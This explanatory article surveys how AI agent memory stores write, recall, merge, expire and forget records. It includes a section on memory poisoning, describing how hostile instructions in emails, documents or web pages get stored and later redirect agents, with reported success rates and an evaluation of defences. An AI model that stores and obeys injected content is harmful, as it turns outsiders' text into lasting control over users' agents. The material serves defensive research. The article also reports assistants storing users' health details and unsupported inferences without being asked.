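# How AI agents remember, recall, merge, expire and forget, and the risks of each operation

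## What an agent's memory contains and what the five operations do

Agent memory is the set of records, called the memory store, that an AI agent keeps outside its language model and reuses in later conversations and tasks. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, to work on a task over many steps. It reads messages, calls other software and acts on the results. Coding assistants use memory to follow a project's conventions from week to week, and personal assistants use it to plan around a user's home city without asking for it again. Five operations use or change the memory store: remember, recall, merge, expire and forget.

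### Why a language model needs an outside store

Without a persistent store, an agent has information only in its model's weights and context window. The weights, the numbers set by training, hold general knowledge and don't change while people use the model. The context window, the text the model processes at one time, holds the current conversation, and the program around the model clears it when the session ends. Something a user mentions in March is therefore unavailable in a June session. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in memory to these limits. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reset also makes safety easier to check, because a designer has to examine only the current prompt and tool calls. A persistent store removes this benefit, because a record from months ago can influence, or even authorize,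 the next action.

A longer context window solves part of the problem. Windows have grown from several thousand tokens (word fragments) to hundreds of thousands or even millions (Gou, 2026, *From Long Context to Selective Memory*), so a program could paste in a user's whole history. The model would then have to process all of it, and repeated or obsolete statements would dilute the few that matter. *MRMS* (Li and Shi-Nash, 2026), a company's technical report, argues that a transcript of any length does not separate a lasting preference from a temporary instruction, or a verified fact from a guess.

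Developers could instead train new facts into the model's weights. Han and colleagues compare this approach with an outside store, which allows explicit additions, revisions, merges and deletions and gives the strongest support for tracing where a fact came from and logging its removal. A fact in the weights is hard to locate, so correcting it may require further editing or retraining. The outside store's weakness is that it depends on how well the system writes records and finds them again.

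Many of the methods for finding stored memories come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages in a document collection and adds them to the prompt. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish agent memory from RAG by where the content originates. Classical RAG searches sources that somebody else maintains, while an agent's memory comes from its own interactions. They acknowledge that the distinction has become less clear, and that researchers in both fields claim some of the same systems.

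### What a record holds

Suppose that an assistant stores four statements about a woman named Ana, word for word, and then writes a summary of them:

- r1 (3 March): "Ana lives in Lisbon"
- r2 (10 May): "Ana is in Berlin this week"
- r3 (2 June): "Ana has moved to Porto"
- r4 (5 June): "Ana takes medicine for epilepsy"
- s1 (6 June): a summary that the agent wrote from r1 to r4

Besides the text, most stores give each record an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A program can then find texts of similar meaning by measuring the distance between their embeddings, so a question about Ana's address can lead to r1 even though the two share almost no words. But Li and Shi-Nash warn that two records can be close together and still differ in source, scope or truth. Records r1 and r3 are probably close together, since both concern where Ana lives.

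A memory record needs more than one time field. *LEDGER* (2026), a design for auditable agent memory, adopts a rule from temporal databases that separates the period in which a fact was true from the time the system recorded it. The date on r3 is the day the assistant was told about the move, but the move itself may have happened in May. r2 stops being true when the week ends, even if nobody tells the assistant. When r3 arrives, a store with a validity field can set an end date for r1 and keep its text.

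A source field records who or what supplied the statement, and a lineage field lists the other records from which the system made this one. Li and Shi-Nash include text in their record format so that people can inspect the memory, an embedding so that the system can find it, a source to make it accountable, and a revision history to prevent silent overwriting. Ding and colleagues define a record as eight fields: the remembered value, a timestamp, what permits the record to influence an action, which users and tasks it applies to, whether the system may revise it, where it came from, which decisions it has affected, and whether it counts as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. They write that most memory systems represent only the value explicitly.

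Actual software falls between these extremes. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for Memory Bank, a hosted memory service, lists a fact, a scope, times of creation, update and expiry, and labels for revisions. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes a common format in which every record can carry a source, a confidence value and an expiry time, and he tested it on five storage systems. The two that use SQL databases store each of these fields in its own column. The other three, mem0, Letta and Cognee, have no dedicated fields for them, so his adapters store the values in tags or general metadata.

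### Raw records, derived records and lineage

r1 to r4 are raw records: they hold what somebody said, unaltered. s1 is a derived record, because the agent made it from other records. Profile lines, extracted facts and lessons from past tasks are derived too. So are embeddings, and they are less opaque than they look, since an attacker can largely reconstruct a text from its embedding.

Commercial systems routinely produce derived records. According to the *memory types* page of its AWS documentation, Amazon's AgentCore Memory first stores the raw conversation, then extracts information from it in the background and consolidates the result with what the long-term store already holds. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 967 derived records from 2,795 turns of conversation in LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long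 dialogues. Of 35 secrets planted in the conversations, the model copied 14 exactly into a derived record and carried over the topic of 22. A summary can therefore hold a second copy of a detail, and its text doesn't show which message the detail came from.

Lineage supplies that connection. Ameur and colleagues treat it as a graph in which each derived record points to its parents, which may have parents of their own. Raw records have no parents. A record's closure is the record itself and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. For example, the parents of s1 are r1, r2, r3 and r4, so the closure of r4 contains r4 and s1, the embeddings of both, and any profile the agent later writes from s1.

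A model's output doesn't show which parts of the prompt the model used, so the system needs a rule for identifying a record's parents. Ameur and colleagues compare two. Their "sound" rule counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the record. The selective rule counts only likely parents, which in their experiments were the three records whose embeddings were closest to that of the new text. Only the sound rule guarantees that the content of a record outside the closure of r4 doesn't depend on r4, because the prompt that produced the record contained neither r4 nor anything derived from it. (If Ana mentions her epilepsy again in another message, that message has its own closure.) The selective rule can miss a parent, because the model may copy a detail from the fourth-closest record. The sound rule can include unrelated records, so if the assistant had a dozen of them in its context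 when it wrote s1, all of them become parents.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, sets a weaker requirement that every derived record point to at least one raw episode or artifact, such as a command's output. Records without sufficient provenance go to review. These pointers make it possible to check a claim against some evidence, but they are hardly enough to find every copy of a fact.

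### The five operations as changes to the store

Let M be everything the store holds, and let L be the live records in M, which are those that recall may return. Each operation changes M, L, or neither. Munirathinam defines the same five operations and calls them the smallest set that covers the workflows of the memory software he surveyed. His format is an independent researcher's draft, not an accepted standard, but its definitions are precise enough to build on.

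Remember adds a record r, so that M becomes M ∪ {r}. An agent can store a statement without accepting it as true. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) splits the store into confirmed facts, claims that await verification, and a history of replaced and rejected claims, and a new claim can go to any of the three. Because r4 is about Ana's health, there is an earlier question of whether it should be stored at all.

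Recall takes a query q and returns a small set of records from L. In Li and Shi-Nash's design, the system first filters records by permission and status, then searches the rest by embedding, and finally follows links to evidence, contradictions and replacements. Suppose somebody asks the assistant on 7 June where to send Ana a parcel. Records r1, r2 and r3 each name a city, so the system needs a way to select r3.

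Recall is nominally a read operation, but many systems also write something each time they perform it. Generative Agents, an early simulation of characters with memories, updates a record's recency whenever the simulation retrieves it. The memorywire format lets an operator expire records that nobody has recalled for a given number of days, which works only if the store logs each recall. In *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, Orogat and Mansour (2026) propose that every recall should raise the standing of the records it touches. Their example is a project deadline that a user looks up every week. If recall is read-only, these lookups do nothing to protect the entry, and the system later evicts it by age while keeping a note about lunch preferences. The drawback of their proposal is that asking a question about Ana changes what the store keeps.

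Merge replaces a set C of records with a single record z, so that M becomes (M \ C) ∪ {z}. In *MEMOIR* (2026), a design for long-running agents, the model generates z from C, and the replacement happens only if z is short enough and two scores comparing z with C clear their thresholds. The default in memorywire is cruder, as the caller names one record to keep and the system drops the duplicates. *MEMOIR* also has a "digest" operation, which adds a new record and leaves its sources alone. s1 is a digest as long as r1 to r4 remain, and it becomes a merge once the system discards them. Any merge first requires the same-fact decision, the judgement whether a new record describes a fact that the store already holds. For r1, r2 and r3, this means deciding whether they are three versions of one fact, or two versions of one fact and a record of a trip.

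Expire removes records from L, or from M altogether, when a rule applies. The simplest rule is a time-to-live (TTL), a fixed period after which a record lapses. Munirathinam's rules can also combine age, type, low confidence and long disuse. r2 went out of date within days, whereas r4 may hold for the rest of Ana's life, so one period may not suit both.

Forget removes records at a person's request. The request names particular records or gives a filter, and memorywire rejects a request with neither, so a careless call cannot wipe the store. If Ana asks the assistant to forget r4, what should happen to s1?

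### Retiring a record and erasing it

The terms "expire" and "forget" don't specify whether the system keeps a record's content. A system retires a record by removing it from L but keeping it in M, so that the agent can no longer recall it. It erases a record by removing the content so that nobody can recover it.

Retirement makes sense for r1 because the statement is wrong about where Ana lives but still accurately records what somebody said on 3 March. Li and Shi-Nash mark such records "superseded", meaning that a newer record about the same fact has replaced them, and use a separate status, "retired", for records that only an audit or a historical reconstruction may use. Retirement looks much less adequate for r4 after a request from Ana.

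Software uses "forget" for both retirement and erasure. In memorywire, the default "forget" is a soft delete, which counts as retirement because it preserves the audit trail. A caller has to ask for a hard delete, which Munirathinam intends for demands under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In Orogat and Mansour's model, forgetting lowers a record's influence step by step but never destroys the record. Ding and colleagues' "forget" leaves a tombstone, a marker that a record existed and was deleted, and requires the system to extend the deletion to summaries, embeddings and other derived copies. Even a hard delete may not fully erase a record because, as Ameur and colleagues note, deleted rows can remain in a database's free pages and in backups.

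The choice also decides whether anyone can reverse the operation. Google's Memory Bank saves an unalterable copy each time a memory is created or modified, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* page. *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a command for returning to an earlier copy and a 48-hour period for recovering a deleted memory, which is in effect only retired during that time.

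| Operation | What changes in the store | Can the system undo it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | M gains a record | Yes, by removing the record, though anything derived from it stays | False, hostile or unwanted content enters |
| Recall | No text changes; many systems update access times | The store needs no repair, but actions based on the records stand | A wrong or outdated record comes back |
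| Merge | One record replaces several | Only if the system kept the originals or an earlier revision | Details disappear, or separate facts become one |
| Expire | A rule retires or erases records | Yes after retirement, no after erasure | Records lapse too early or too late |
| Forget | A request retires or erases records | Yes after retirement, no after erasure | Copies survive elsewhere |

### How surveys divide the same ground

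Few surveys use these five names. Hu and colleagues have three operators: formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation corresponds to remember and retrieval to recall. Evolution covers merge, expire and forget, since it consolidates redundant entries, resolves conflicts and discards what has little use. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that academic surveys use "formation", "management" and "retrieval", while the Hindsight framework uses "retain", "recall" and "reflect". The *Memory Operations* page in the documentation for MemEngine, a software library, lists store, recall, manage and optimize, with forgetting as an optional part of "manage". Han and colleagues also count five recurring operations, but theirs are construction, management, retrieval, consolidation together with forgetting, and evaluation together with governance.

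Some differences in terminology can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Gou uses "recall" only for restoring model states that a system has already computed and saved. Most authors would also call it recall when a system fetches stored text and puts it into the prompt, but Gou calls this "retrieve-and-inject". He separates the two because the model has to process the fetched text again, which takes much more computation. His "forget" covers both removing a memory and only giving it less weight.

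Ding and colleagues use the longest list, with ten stages from observing to rollback. Rollback is their term for reversing the decisions that a bad record caused. They coded 435 works by the stages each one touches. Retrieval appears in 269 works and writing in 200, compared with 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback. They present the collection as an overview of the field, not a complete count, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but research on removing records is clearly scarcer than research on writing and retrieving them.

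## Writing to memory, and how false or unwanted records get in

In many memory systems, a language model writes the records. It selects what seems worth keeping from a conversation or a tool's output and compares it with the existing records.

### From a message to a record

Mem0, a commercial memory system with an open-source edition, writes to memory in two steps (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). For each exchange, it calls a model to extract facts, then calls the model again to fit those facts into the store.

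The extraction call receives the newest pair of messages (usually one from the user and one from the assistant), the ten messages before them, and a summary of the whole conversation, which a separate process periodically refreshes. The model returns a list of candidate facts from the newest pair, using the older text only to interpret it. If Ana writes "I'm staying there until Friday", the earlier messages show where "there" is.

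The update step takes each candidate separately. The system fetches the ten stored memories whose embeddings are closest to the candidate and gives them to the model, which selects one of four operations:

- ADD creates a new memory when the store has no equivalent.
- UPDATE adds complementary detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP ("no operation") leaves the store as it is.

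Suppose Ana's statements reach Mem0 as messages. On 3 March the store is empty, so the model should choose ADD for the candidate "Ana lives in Lisbon" (r1). On 10 May the candidate is "Ana is in Berlin this week" (r2), and the search probably returns r1, because both are about where Ana is. The model should choose ADD again, because Ana can live in Lisbon while visiting Berlin. NOOP would lose the trip, which hardly matters after a week. If the model treats Berlin as contradicting Lisbon and chooses DELETE, it does more damage, because it removes Ana's home city over a short trip. This is more likely if the extraction call has shortened the message to "Ana is in Berlin", because the update step works from the candidate fact and no longer has the words "this week".

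Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, using GPT-4o-mini for every call. A judge model accepted 66.9% of Mem0's answers, compared with 72.9% when the answering model received the entire conversation. The median response took 0.7 seconds with Mem0 and 9.9 seconds with the full conversation. Extraction therefore made responses much faster but lost some information, at least on conversations of about 26,000 tokens, which fit easily into a current context window.

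In April 2026 the company withdrew UPDATE and DELETE. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and deletion sometimes removed facts that would have mattered later. The new version makes one model call and only adds memories, so r1 and r2 would both be kept, and the system would have to decide at recall which one applies. The migration guide in Mem0's *Platform* documentation gives a median extraction time of about one second, down from two. It also warns that stores will keep growing, and suggests expiry dates or periodic clean-up for customers with a limit on the number of memories.

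### Who starts a write

Writes also differ in what triggers them and who determines their content. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels.

In a user-requested write, the agent stores what someone tells it to remember. In an automatic write, the model follows the developer's standing instructions and decides whether each new piece of content is relevant or important enough to save. In a background write, the model summarizes the conversation when it reaches a length limit or the session ends, and the summary goes into the store. In the fourth kind of write, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, which later directs its actions instead of only informing them.

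A request from the user is the clearest evidence of consent, but a language model processes its whole context as one sequence, so the agent can mistake other text, such as an instruction in a web page, for a user's request. Automatic writes depend on how the model interprets a vague policy. Background summaries draw on everything in the context, and Dash, Ge and colleagues note that the prompts for them typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

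Background processing also changes what the user can see. Mem0's current interface returns the status "pending" and an event number for a write request, and the application has to check later whether the write succeeded. The conversation doesn't have to wait for extraction, but the assistant may reply before there is any stored text to show the user for approval.

Automatic writes seem to dominate in practice. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit memory request, and ChatGPT initiated the rest. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they could have missed some with unusual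 wording, but hardly enough to change this result.

### Guesses and passing states stored as facts

A wrong answer from an agent doesn't show whether the error arose when the system wrote, changed or recalled the record. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the memory store after each session. They scripted the lives of 20 fictional users, generated about 30,000 rounds of conversation between these users and an assistant, and marked 14,948 facts that a memory system should capture. GPT-4o scored what each system stored.

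In the table below, coverage is the share of marked facts that the system extracted (the benchmark calls it recall). Accuracy measures how much of what it stored was correct. The assistant in these conversations also mentions plausible false details that the user never confirms, and the fourth column gives the share of these that the system did not store. Zep offers no way to list what it extracted from a session, so it has scores only for updates.

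| System | Coverage | Accuracy | False details kept out | Updates made correctly | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 75.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% |

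In one of the benchmark's examples of faulty extraction, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, and the system stores that the user dislikes parrots. Updates fail mostly because the system never extracted the fact it needed to revise.

Most of the inaccuracy in Mem0's memory was in surplus entries that matched no fact marked in the benchmark. Entries that matched a marked fact scored 86.3% for accuracy. The other 5,735 entries, about a third of the total, scored only about 14%, calculated from the published counts. A system that stored fewer marginal details would probably look much better in the accuracy column.

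Storing less also means missing facts that should be kept. Memobase kept out four-fifths of the false details but captured only one in seven of the facts it should have stored. MemOS had the best coverage of those facts but also let in the most false details. When Chen and colleagues padded the conversations with irrelevant material to about a million tokens per user, MemOS's coverage rose to 81.9%, but it kept out only 28.9% of the false details, and Mem0's coverage fell to 3.2%. Some of the benchmark's creators work for the company that develops MemOS, which leads on most measures, so an independent replication would be useful.

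Training a model specifically for extraction helps a great deal. *MemReader* (2026) reports 96.6% coverage and 94.6% correct updates on the shorter version of the same benchmark with a 4-billion-parameter model, so the technique is not limited to the low figures from 2025. Even so, MemOS gave the most correct final answers in that comparison, and scripted conversations may be easier to extract from than real ones.

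Using real ChatGPT histories, Dash, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each memory entry followed from the user's history. It judged 77% of entries to be stated or paraphrased, 14% logically inferred, 5% weakly supported, and 4% unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. In another, a user asked for a more interesting occupation for somebody who was apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT stored the new occupation as a fact. The 4% is probably too high, because GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files that would have supported some entries. The study also found that, on average, 84% of an entry's words occur somewhere in the user's history. Its headline finding presents this as 84% of memories being grounded in what users wrote, but an entry can reuse a person's words while changing their meaning.

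Some entries also recorded passing states. About half of all entries described something psychological, and 14% of those entries recorded emotions, such as feeling lonely at times. Such an entry may be accurate when it is written but misleading a year later, as r2 is after Ana flies home.

Careful wording and a source label limit the damage from such entries. ChatGPT stored one figurative remark as "User describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas", which is true as a record of what the user said. "The user asked for bands like Nirvana" would have been equally safe. Mem0's older version often ignored statements by the assistant, but the current one stores them with the same weight as the user's, so "I've booked your flight for March 3" becomes a memory. The company reports that correct answers to questions about the assistant's earlier statements rose from 46.4% to 98.2% on LongMemEval,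 a test of long-term chat memory. But the unconfirmed details in *HaluMem* were also statements by the assistant. Labeling each memory with its speaker would preserve the added coverage and let the system give unconfirmed statements less weight during recall.

### Records the user never asked for

A user may not want the agent to keep a record even if it is accurate. For example, Ana mentions her epilepsy medicine (r4) to get help with something, and an automatic write may turn the remark into a permanent health record.

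OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash, Wu and colleagues found that 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its special categories, which include health, religion and ethnic origin. Health data was the most common of these. Of the users with stored memories, 54% had at least one special-category entry.

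These percentages are estimates because GPT-4o labelled the entries. On a sample of 100 entries, two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. The label for psychological content, which applied to 52% of entries, was more reliable, with 93% agreement between humans and GPT-4o.

The obvious defence is to ask users before storing a memory. The study didn't test this, but its counts suggest how often users would be asked. In conversations that produced any memory, ChatGPT wrote an entry for about one prompt in eleven. People asked that often would soon get annoyed and approve everything. Asking only about special-category data would mean roughly one question in 160 prompts. That seems tolerable if the system can recognise such data, but the labelling results suggest that it would miss some and flag other data by mistake.

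Dash, Wu and colleagues propose to act earlier, with a tool called Attribution Shield that warns the user what ChatGPT might infer and suggests more neutral wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. They report that over 94% of the reworded queries no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. When they compared embeddings, the best model's rewordings had an average similarity of 0.59 to the original queries, where 1 would be a perfect match. That score doesn't measure whether the answers were still as useful. Users who hide that a question is about them also lose some of the personal advice that memory is supposed to improve.

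### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour. It builds on prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or email takes effect while the agent is reading it. An injected instruction normally disappears when the session ends, so the attacker has to get it in front of the agent again. But if the agent stores the instruction even once, later sessions retrieve it from memory without further action by the attacker. The instruction usually comes without a verified record of its source, and the model treats it as established knowledge.

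Published success rates vary widely because the attackers and the agents differ. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker only an ordinary user's access to agents whose users share one memory store. The attacker tried, for example, to make a later question about one patient return another patient's data. Giving each user a separate store prevents this attack, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account.

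Separate stores don't stop hostile content from outside. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested personal assistants that read incoming messages, using five agent designs and four language models. The attacker could only send messages. The storage rate was very high, which is less surprising given that current agents of this kind tend to retain every interaction.

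Dash, Ge and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with hostile content in the documents, emails and web pages they processed. HERMES writes to memory more readily and loads its stored memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw recalls a memory only when it calls a search tool. Both agents ran on the same language model, so the gap between them in the table comes largely from how they write and recall.

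In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated Dong and colleagues' attack on a medical-records agent and varied the records already in the agent's memory. Six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, were enough to make the attack fail most of the time.

| Test | Hostile record got in | Later behaviour changed |
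|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, ordinary user, shared store | 98.2% | 76.8% |
| Torres and colleagues, incoming messages | about 98% | about 60% |
| Dash, Ge and colleagues, HERMES | 66.7% | 64.7% of the cases that got in |
| Dash, Ge and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% of the cases that got in |
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, empty store | 100% | 62% |
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, six legitimate records | 26.7% | 6.7% |

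About 43% of attempts on HERMES changed its later behaviour, compared with about 5% on OpenClaw. These figures combine the two stages for each class of attack, then average the results across classes.

The effect of existing records is encouraging, but it comes from a small experiment with one pair of patients, one question and 50 variants of the attack. The agent recalled at most three records at a time, so correct records about the patient competed with the hostile ones for those places. In a parallel test with Llama-3.1-8B, the hostile record got in almost every time, but the success rate still fell from 52.9% to zero, apparently because the model followed the correct examples beside it. Both explanations depend on legitimate records about the same subject, so a topic on which the agent has no records yet is probably still exposed. A large store gives little protection by itself. *SMSR*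 (Sharma, 2026) cites an earlier attack that achieved a 62% success rate with one hostile entry among 23,000, although that attacker could write to the store directly.

### Defences against poisoning and what they cost

The simplest defence is to write less to memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues recommend a precise policy on what the agent may store, and their results support it. Plausible false facts that contained no instructions entered memory in 8.3% of cases with OpenClaw, which is more conservative about what it stores, and in 64.5% with HERMES. An agent that stores less also learns less from its work, but their experiment doesn't measure how much less.

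Filters that scan incoming text for attacks miss many attempts to poison memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four detectors that other researchers had built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, caught 67.7% of the poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. CommandSans caught 52.3% but flagged 45% of harmless inputs, which would make an assistant nearly unusable. Retraining it cut false alarms to 8.7% and raised detection to 61%. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not improve it. It detected 84.4% of attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts. A false network policy reads just like a true one, so a better classifier may not solve this.

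Torres and colleagues use a policy to restrict what the agent may save, and they check each memory again when the agent retrieves it. They report that this greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

User confirmation is a weak defence when the attacker is the user. In the setting that Dong and colleagues studied, the user's feedback helps decide whether the agent keeps a record, so the attacker can approve it. Confirmation makes more sense against content from outsiders, but the agent still has to show the person the exact text it intends to store. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested a class of attack that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary "yes" to something else. It got into OpenClaw's memory in 67.9% of cases, more than any other class they tested.

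Trust scores are a more gradual approach. Sunil and colleagues score each candidate record on several checks, including whether its code is safe and whether it works when the system runs it again in isolation. The score then falls with age, and the system doesn't recall records that score below a threshold. They found the threshold hard to set, because a strict one rejected every record, including the legitimate ones, and a loose one let subtle attacks through. Lowering scores with age also works badly for lasting facts, such as Ana's epilepsy.

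Sharma checks where a record came from instead of judging its content. A trusted server signs each record with a secret key when it is written, and the agent recalls only records with a valid signature. In tests on 15 business scenarios, this reduced the success rate of unsigned insertions from 93–100% to zero. The agent gave useful answers to 90% of harmless queries. But a signature shows only that a record came through the proper channel, so a hostile user who talks to the agent, or a hostile email that the agent summarises, can still produce a record with a valid signature. Changing the key also invalidates every memory signed with the old one.

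For hostile records that carry a valid signature, Sharma adds random sampling. The system fetches the m records closest to the query, draws k of them at random, and has the model answer from that sample alone. It repeats this n times. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer that has the majority label. If t of the m records are hostile, the probability that one sample contains none of them is

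p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every sample with a hostile record gives a malicious answer. The attack then needs such a record in more than half of the samples. With one hostile record among 20, and five samples of five records each, p is 0.75 and the attack succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. Sharma observed 8.0% in 450 trials.

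This certified bound holds whatever the hostile records contain, as long as their number stays within the assumed limit. It weakens quickly as that number grows. The same formula gives about 40% for two hostile records among the 20 and about 68% for three. The system also needs five answers and five judgements for each question, and the share of harmless queries with a useful answer falls to 85%. The judge is another uncertainty, since a deployed agent will often have no answer key for deciding whether a reply is malicious.

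Sharma argues that a filter looking only at content can't offer a comparable guarantee, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant and false entry that passes it. The proof assumes an attacker with unlimited attempts and leaves out the case of a filter that rejects everything, which would be safe but useless. Content filters can still help, since PromptArmor stopped two-thirds of the attempts, but nobody can say in advance which attacks it will miss.

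## Recalling records, and what goes wrong when the wrong ones return

A poisoned or mistaken record has no effect until the agent recalls it. Recalling a true record can also do harm if it belongs to another task or reaches somebody who shouldn't see it.

### From a question to an answer

In the standard procedure, the system forms a query, scores the stored records against it, takes the k highest-scoring records ("top-k recall"), and puts their text into the model's context. The model then answers from that text.

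Suppose the system searches its records using the question "Where should I send Ana's parcel?" It compares the question's embedding with each record's, typically by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Records r1 (Lisbon), r2 (Berlin) and r3 (Porto) should all score well. If k is 1, the model may receive only the Lisbon record. If k is 4, the system probably also returns the summary s1, because it mentions where Ana lives, and the model then receives the details of her epilepsy medicine too.

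Some assistants skip the scoring and paste a user's memories in front of every conversation. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) notes that long context windows have made this popular. It avoids misses, but it dilutes the relevant memories with irrelevant ones, as a full transcript does.

### The scoring rule of Generative Agents

Similarity alone treats a remark from this morning like one from last year. *Generative Agents* (2023) added two other signals for its simulated characters:

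score = α₁ · relevance + α₂ · importance + α₃ · recency

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the query and the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it creates the memory. For example, it rated cleaning a room 2 and asking somebody out on a date 8. The program scales all three signals to the range from 0 to 1 and sets every weight α to 1. It then adds the top-ranked memories that fit in the context window to the prompt.

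Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. It falls to about 0.89 after a day and about 0.03 after 30 days, halving roughly every six days.

The clock counts from the last retrieval, so every recall sets recency back to 1. Imagine that an assistant with this rule guesses from a single dinner order that Ana is vegetarian. She asks for a restaurant every Friday, and each time the system recalls the guess and restarts its clock. Its recency therefore never falls below 0.995^168, or about 0.43. A correct record of the same age that nobody has needed is down to 0.03 after a month. To outrank the guess, it would need a lead of about 0.4 in relevance and importance combined, even on the day when the guess is at its weakest. (This leaves out the scaling, which changes recency very little in a store with both new and old records.)

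The score doesn't measure whether a record is true, so a frequently used error stays near the top as easily as a fact does. Orogat and Mansour's proposal to raise a record's standing each time it is recalled has the same weakness. Measuring a record's age from the date of the original statement would let the guess's score fall over time, but the score for Ana's home address would fall too.

### How newer systems search

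*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* claims that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. That may be true of the general idea, but several systems from 2026 focus mainly on relevance. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sorts current methods into similarity search, search along the links of a graph, and search that the model directs as it goes. Many systems combine them.

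Similarity search now often combines two methods. Embeddings find paraphrases, while a word-matching formula such as BM25, which gives rare words more weight, finds exact names and identifiers that embeddings can confuse. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) tested each method separately with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that either one alone was less accurate than both together. The system still beat its best competitor with either method alone, so combining them accounted for only part of its lead.

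A language model can also rescore the search results. Doing this for every query is slow, so the system in *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) saves the model's relevance scores and uses them to estimate many of the remaining scores. It improved answer accuracy by up to 6.62% over plain embedding search, and it still worked when the model directly scored only 17.5% of the candidates.

*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores memories in a graph. The model picks starting memories, judges whether they answer the question, and follows links to others if they don't. After the task, it adjusts the links among the memories it recalled. To strengthen a link of weight w, it adds (1 − w)c, where c is its confidence in the change, so a link of 0.5 rises to 0.9 if c is 0.8. Misleading links lose weight by a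 similar rule. Use again affects later ranking, but here the system takes account of how the answer turned out. If it mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, it can strengthen the links that led to the error.

### Missed and irrelevant records

*LongMemEval* (2024) is one of the most common tests of recall. It has 500 questions, each with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens in the usual version. They test whether an assistant can extract a fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, notice that a fact has changed, and admit when the history doesn't contain the answer.

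The table shows results from August and September 2026. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) introduces a system called StateMem, and *MemRetriever* (2026) compares a fixed embedding search with searches directed by a language model. The studies used different models and judges, so only results from the same study are comparable.

| System | Correct answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
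| Song and colleagues' graph, GPT-4o-mini | 65.1% | Song and colleagues |
| Zep, GPT-4o-mini | 63.8% | Song and colleagues |
| MIRIX, GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | Song and colleagues |
| StateMem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* |
| Mem0, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.4% | *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* |
| Whole history in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* |
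| MemOS, top 5 by embedding | 77.2% | *MemRetriever* |
| Search directed by Qwen3.7-Max | 82.8% | *MemRetriever* |
| Search directed by DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 83.4% | *MemRetriever* |

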